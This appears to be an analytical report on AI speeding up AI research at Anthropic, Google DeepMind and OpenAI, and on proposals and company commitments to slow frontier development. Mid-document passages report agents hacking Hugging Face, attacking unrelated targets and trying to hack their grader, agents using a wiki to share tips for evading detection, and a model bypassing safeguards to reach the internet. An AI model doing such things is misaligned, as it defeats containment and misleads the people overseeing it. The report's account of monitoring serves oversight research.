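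The headline figure in Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 types of task at the lowest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type. A separate Claude model then rated the tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

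In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 (collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5. The underlying change since February may have been smaller than the increase to 26% suggests, because a task counts towards that figure only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement would have moved many of them over the threshold.

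The index's most obvious weakness is that Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. The ratings could be biased even if the models don't favor themselves, because written records capture an agent's work in detail but may miss the conversation in which a researcher chose the question. According to 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, outside verification would need a method that companies share and a check of the judging model by a third party or by another company's model.

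To measure oversight, Anthropic reports what share of agents' actions pass through a monitor, how quickly review follows, and how often a case goes to a person. About 30,000 agents were active at once on its most-used internal platform alone. In August the monitors covered 100% of actions. They examined more than a billion decisions as agents made them and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week, and people reviewed the 50 or so with the highest priority.

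Full coverage is reassuring only if the monitors work. A monitor that never noticed anything would also have 100% coverage, and an even lower rate of blocked actions. The missing number is how often the system catches misbehaviour planted by testers. 박정환's summary lists this rate among what outsiders would need, along with independent attempts to get past the monitors.

Anthropic examined how it used computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety research received 6% of the computation for AI research and development, and 12% of the computation for the AI-led part of that work. The company notes that safety research usually needs less computation than training frontier models, so these shares don't represent its whole safety effort. They also depend on what the company labels as safety, and one unusually large experiment could change a single week's figures. To check these figures,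 an outsider would need the company's definitions and would have to repeat the classification on a random sample.

Anthropic expects all these numbers to change if companies agree to pace development, and plans to have embedded evaluators check them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of the three measurements shows how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. METR investigated that question inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica (2026)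 points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not get unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

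Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone would also be consistent with a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. Data on unreleased internal models rule that out. Anthropic's own recent estimates had been at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, so METR's figure continued a rising series.

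METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and sees no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

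Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are uncertain about it too.

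The same problem had come up earlier in the year, when Anthropic argued that AI was not responsible for Mythos Preview's unexpectedly large gains. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company attributing them to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Details that would show whether a person or an AI made an advance are often useful to competitors.

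### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling a year. To double the total to four a year while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so research on methods has to go three times as fast.

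That research needs people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the output takes nine times as much work, because 3² = 9. Cotra's range for this step is 4 to 9. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the speed-up needed today to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The two numbers are surprisingly close, but Cotra considers the first very uncertain, and the second is the kind of self-report that METR criticised.

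Estimates of how researcher productivity translates into overall AI progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up researchers about fivefold would double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the gain its staff were then reporting, or around 40-fold. If a staff survey showed a 12-fold gain, AI would have more than doubled the pace of progress by Redwood's estimate but would still be far from doubling it by Anthropic's. Surveys are therefore a poor way to detect faster progress until people agree on the conversion.

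Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% share, using this relationship:

progress in methods ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Tripling a company's progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if its research compute stays on its old path, but only three times as much if the company also triples that compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. When he counts this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

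This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, since the compute used for experiments is separate from the compute used to train the final model. It is partly a question of how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had given it more experiments to run, AI also deserves some credit for what the chips produced. But Tadepalli's version matters in practice because it implies that limiting research compute would slow progress even if AI labour kept growing.

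### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

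This happened even though AI made 91.3% of the company's code changes as of September, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). Only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a batch of changes to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people still set the direction, repeatedly corrected the AI or rewrote core parts. This is what the slow-step example would look like in a real company.

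On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

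Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal, but the overall pace could stay the same because the remaining problems are getting harder. Releasing four models that trade speed against depth in different ways also fills the release schedule without necessarily advancing the frontier faster. Or the situation may have changed after September. The October report is the better evidence because it came with measurements, while the accounts of the interview give no figure for the size of the effect.

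OpenAI has published a range of metrics similar to Anthropic's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* lists them as staff productivity, how often researchers run experiments, how much they use coding agents on different kinds of research, and how often the agents succeed. OpenAI also reports how often people had to intervene, broken down by the estimated length of the task. This breakdown is especially useful because it applies something like METR's time horizon to a company's real work.

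### What outsiders can compare and check

The published figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind look comparable at first.

| Measure | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Code by AI | over 90% of contributions (September) | 91.3% of changes (September) |
| Work with little human direction | Claude led 26% of research and development (August) | 11.9% of merge requests (September) |
| Pace of progress | about double (METR) | no significant speed-up |

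Only the first row measures nearly the same thing at both companies, and its two figures are almost equal. In the second row, Anthropic's figure comes from a model's judgement about many kinds of research task, while Google's comes from counting instructions in software work. A one-line fix and a month's project can each be one merge request. In the third row, each company uses its own capability index, and outsiders can't recalculate either from public data. These figures therefore don't show that AI helps Anthropic twice as much as it helps Google.

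These measures would also be easy to distort if a law relied on them. If a regulator limited the share of fully autonomous changes under Google's definition, engineers could meet the limit by typing a third instruction. Companies would have a reason to keep people nominally in charge of work those people no longer directed.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommends that companies gather better evidence by tracking the pace of software progress, testing whether AI can complete hard research tasks by itself, and measuring productivity with randomised trials as well as surveys. Randomised trials assign tasks by chance to be done with or without AI, so the results don't depend on people's impressions of how long the work would otherwise have taken. The trials would still miss effects that appear only when a whole company reorganises around AI.

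Chan and colleagues also propose measuring whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety research, and whether oversight keeps pace. Two companies with the same total speed-up could differ greatly on both measures. *Comprehension Audits* adds that none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's metrics shows whether staff still understand the systems they are building, and that neither company has proposed a level at which its metrics would trigger limits.

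Outsiders can test released models and spot a change in their rate of improvement, as Epoch AI does, but they can't tell from those scores how much of the change came from AI. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found after a workshop of specialists that outsiders depend on companies' patchy voluntary disclosures for that information. METR's assessment went much further than any of these disclosures, but it was done with Anthropic's agreement, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators examine the redacted evidence without having to reveal it to the company's competitors.

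## Company commitments to slow down, from safety frameworks to the 2026 accord

AI companies can slow down without a new law, because they decide when to train and release their models. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if developers didn't agree to it quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

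No leading developer paused, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, the same year. The letter gave no way to tell whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4, and nobody had the authority to check. That July, seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on matters such as security testing before release, but none limited how fast the companies could develop AI.

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, and he compares a slowdown then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good objection to pausing to study those models, but a weaker one to the plan for shared rules and outside audits, which take time to set up however capable the models are. Leading companies didn't jointly promise outside audits of their safety controls until September 2026.

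### Safety frameworks

After the letter, companies began making promises that depend on what a model can do. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

A typical framework has three parts:

1. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
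2. A test indicates whether a model has that ability or is close to it.
3. A rule tells the company what to do if the model crosses the threshold. Usually it must add safeguards, such as filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the model, or hold the model back until it has them.

A safety framework slows a company down only if its safety work falls behind, which makes it much easier to accept than a pause of fixed length. But the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

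California's SB 53 already gives these frameworks some legal force. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from June 2026, would add regular reports on a developer's overall risks and require the developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

### From a "Critical" rating to a release

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra is a good test case for what happens when a model reaches the top level of a safety framework. The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

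OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in November 2026 and launched it anyway, with safeguards against misuse. The British AI Security Institute later said its results on the Zero Energy range supported the rating for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra.

The launch didn't necessarily break the 2025 rule, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios. The highest rating on OpenAI's scale affected the conditions of the release but didn't prevent it. Whether the release was reasonable depends on how well the safeguards work, which the Institute's network test didn't measure because the safeguards were switched off.

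Anthropic said this autumn that it, too, had reached one of its own thresholds, the one for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Some voluntary restraint followed within weeks, but Anthropic continued to develop frontier models.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its ability to build larger models got ahead of its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued in the revised policy that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

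This account of the race is plausible, but every company in the race can use it, and if they all accept it, none will stop first. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so critics can fairly ask what the promise was worth if competition was reason enough to drop it. The best reply is that an honest company should withdraw a promise it no longer expects to keep.

A conditional promise could avoid the problem. Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI company that expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a promise is easy to make while nobody can verify what the others are doing. It also requires companies to coordinate, which creates legal difficulties.

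### From the July letter to the accord

By the summer of 2026, some of the pressure for restraint was coming from inside the companies. In July, more than 1,000 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of them would have to carry out a slowdown, unlike most people who signed the 2023 letter.

That month OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier episode, made public later, in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).

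In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei cited the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to slow down. In that incident, agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal forecast, and the incident itself did little economic damage.

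The essay proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The easiest place to start would be an agreement in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

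Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all agreed with Dario Amodei's essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Their agreement did not commit them to anything.

A week later, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before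 a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

The company's commercial work continued during those 11 days. On 29 September OpenAI held its annual developer conference and announced a range of products, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day its president, Greg Brockman, was in Washington to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses President Trump's preferred name for AI.

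### What the accord promises

The other signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the accord asks companies to set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
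2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies already organise their financial controls in a similar way, and the arrangement could catch many careless mistakes. Under the accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and none of the four layers limits how quickly capabilities may advance.

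*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord's text mentions that laws might eventually follow. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". The same newsletter covers the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

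In early December the companies added deadlines to the accord, agreeing to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and setting dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Outsiders will then be able to check whether the companies have met at least these deadlines.

### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's outline for a law

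On 30 November, as Constantin reports, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start pretraining its next models before January, at least six weeks later than planned. The company would use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) from theft. It could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Some news reports conflated this with two separate decisions by Anthropic. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and had restricted its own staff's use of one model during further testing. The table lists the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed between August and November.

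| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | During further testing and work on controls |
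| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, according to Lotz. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is modest compared with the overall rate of progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points. The effect could be even smaller because Anthropic can continue other research in the meantime.

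Besides changing dates, Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. If the transfers last, they could matter more than the six weeks, because they would change what the company works on after January.

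Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that Anthropic's shares, which had started trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence about why people bought the shares, but it counts against the idea that investors automatically punish a company for slowing down.

Capability measurements played little visible part in these decisions. A security failure set off OpenAI's September pause. Amodei described Anthropic's delay as proactive and said no incident had caused it. A company that stops on its own judgement can respond to problems that no benchmark covers, but outsiders can't predict when it will stop again or check whether it was right to stop.

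The November essay would turn some of these choices into law. It outlines rules for companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
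- Embedded evaluators would be compulsory.
- A waiting period would apply before a significantly more capable model could help to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a short version on itself.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lack matching gains in safety and security.

The last rule resembles a company safety framework, except that an outside body would enforce it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is also open to limiting computing power for AI research, but prefers blocking models that lack safeguards because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is necessary. Someone would still have to specify how much safety must improve for a given gain in capability, and researchers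 have better measures of capability than of safety.

### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

These plans rely heavily on embedded evaluators because companies won't hold back unless they can confirm that the others are holding back too. Testing a finished model can't show whether its developer has secretly started training the next one. An evaluator who works in the company's offices, has access to internal systems and can ask questions freely is much more likely to notice.

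Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson. The company promised evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish findings without its editorial control. That right may be more limited than it sounds, because in METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research, which began before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

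Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors. The government requires banks to accept supervisors and enforces this with large fines, while an AI company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator earning a fifth of that will eventually apply to Anthropic, and one earning the same amount will probably depend on the industry's own funders. Karpf expects evaluators and AI companies to end up like Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose books it audited and which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Karpf also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a real check.

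The Enron comparison supports Karpf's worry about money better than his point about legal force. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, and the audits failed anyway, partly because Enron chose and paid the firm. Banks also help pay for their supervisors, through fees to the agencies that employ them, but they can't choose a more lenient supervisor. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore need to specify who appoints them, as well as whether a company must admit them. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, which eases the worry about money, but it would be hard to evaluate every company for free permanently.

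Karpf and Amodei are closer on compulsion than they first appear. In September, Amodei called for governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and his November outline makes evaluators compulsory. They still disagree about whether a voluntary version is a useful first step or mainly makes the company look supervised. Judging by METR's study, the voluntary version has already produced information that nobody outside Anthropic would otherwise have had.

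### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then tend to pay more for less. An agreement between AI companies to slow down could fall under that rule even if their motive is safety.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their argument that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will probably have to show more than similar public statements, since companies can hold the same opinion without making a deal. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep rival executives from meeting.

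Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Lawfare supports clearer protection, arguing that real and perceived legal uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work needn't wait for a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts on the question for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

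An exemption is risky because it would let a few very large companies discuss how fast to release products, and they could use that permission to protect their profits. But guidance would leave a gap, because it only describes what regulators intend to do and doesn't stop private customers, such as the September plaintiffs, from suing.

Antitrust law mainly threatens companies that agree on a pace among themselves, and Amodei himself says they will need government support to do so. It is less of an obstacle to a company slowing down alone or to Congress setting a limit for everyone. A company that slows down alone has made no agreement with its rivals, and OpenAI and Anthropic each announced its delays as its own decision. If Congress set a limit, the companies would be obeying a statute.

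### Who should set the pace

Karpf thinks the companies shouldn't set the pace of AI progress, whatever their intentions. He believes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sincere, but points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the sale. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for instance by making rivals adopt tests it already runs. He predicts that Anthropic will revise the proposals if they get in its way, and the change of policy in February fits that prediction fairly well.

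The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework for regulation with a similar slant, which OpenAI published in June. The framework was far more specific about preventing states from passing their own laws, which would relieve companies of some rules, than about the provisions that would restrain companies. It left policymakers to work out much of how to measure models, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing.

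Amodei's November outline is harder to explain by self-interest alone. It would let outsiders block Anthropic's own training runs. It would also leave states free to go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with the last two positions. A strict law could still favour Anthropic if its rivals found compliance harder, so the outline doesn't refute Karpf. But a company looking only for an advantage could have asked for something much less risky to itself.

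Other critics object to Anthropic's whole strategy. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision as well. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers don't all agree on a remedy, and some want AI to advance faster. When Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

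Amodei answers that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by adopting good practices that competition pushes others to copy. His main example is recruitment. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but maintains that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

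Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to raise safety standards and one to build superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. If even the best company's safety standard is far too low, he argues, raising everyone to it doesn't make up for reaching superintelligence sooner. Amodei concedes that a company can raise others' standards without being in the lead, though with less influence. The case for Anthropic's strategy therefore depends on how much extra influence it gains by leading and how much its lead speeds up everyone else, and neither side has measured these effects.

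Sacks criticises the plan from the opposite direction. Fortune (2026) reports his argument that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In his view, models would wait for approval and American companies would fall behind China, which wouldn't adopt the same constraints. Fortune responds that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Any system that lets testers block a release risks creating queues, but Amodei's outline covers only companies near the frontier, so the queue would be short if the testers had enough staff.

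Slowing down could also delay cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a delay of a year or two could mean many more deaths. But he argues that spending that time on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, and that progress would still seem fast. People could keep using existing models during a slowdown, so they would lose only what newer models would have added. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much risk a year of delay would remove.

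OpenAI has also moved towards accepting limits. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, using a measure of how well models predict text. Neither company supports stopping altogether. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That would still leave the judgement to the company, an arrangement Karpf objects to.

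## The proposal to limit models by how well they predict text

The measure that Altman and Brockman suggested comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare their models by log-perplexity, the average error in a model's next-token predictions. He also published OpenAI's scores, though AI companies almost never disclose theirs. Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own scores and several objections.

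### What log-perplexity measures

A base model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model sees the first three words, and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Doing this for every token in a text gives:

log-perplexity = average of −ln p(next token)

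Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The errors are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. The error is close to zero when the model gives the correct token a high probability, and large when it gives nearly all the probability to other tokens. The score therefore depends on the probabilities the model assigns as well as on how often it guesses correctly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

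A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well. Two people with the same model can exchange a text by sending only the information the model doesn't supply, which takes about −log₂ p bits for a token the model gives probability p. Dividing log-perplexity by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the average bits per token, so a thousand tokens take about 1,430 bits at a log-perplexity of 0.99 and about 1,100 bits at 0.76. Pachocki thinks of pretraining as building a better compressor, and believes most other techniques in AI harness the intelligence this produces.

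No model can reach zero error, because part of any text is unpredictable. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) explains that the inherent uncertainty of language limits both prediction and compression, and that estimating this limit accurately takes too much computation at present. Because of this limit, a small drop in error can be a large share of the possible improvement. If the limit for some text were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would remove about 59% of the avoidable error (0.23 out of 0.39).

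### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) count 13 models since GPT-3.5. The table lists six of them. Its last column gives the probability that the model would have to assign to every correct token to get the same score.

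| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

New capabilities appeared as the scores fell. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that nobody might be testing for them yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

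OpenAI could reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732, the log-perplexity of its unreleased model, to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. Reaching even 0.70 would take almost a year and a half at the slower rate.

### Limits tied to monitoring

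Pachocki wants companies to agree on how to evaluate such models before their first use and how to look for flaws in their safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. Companies would also commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

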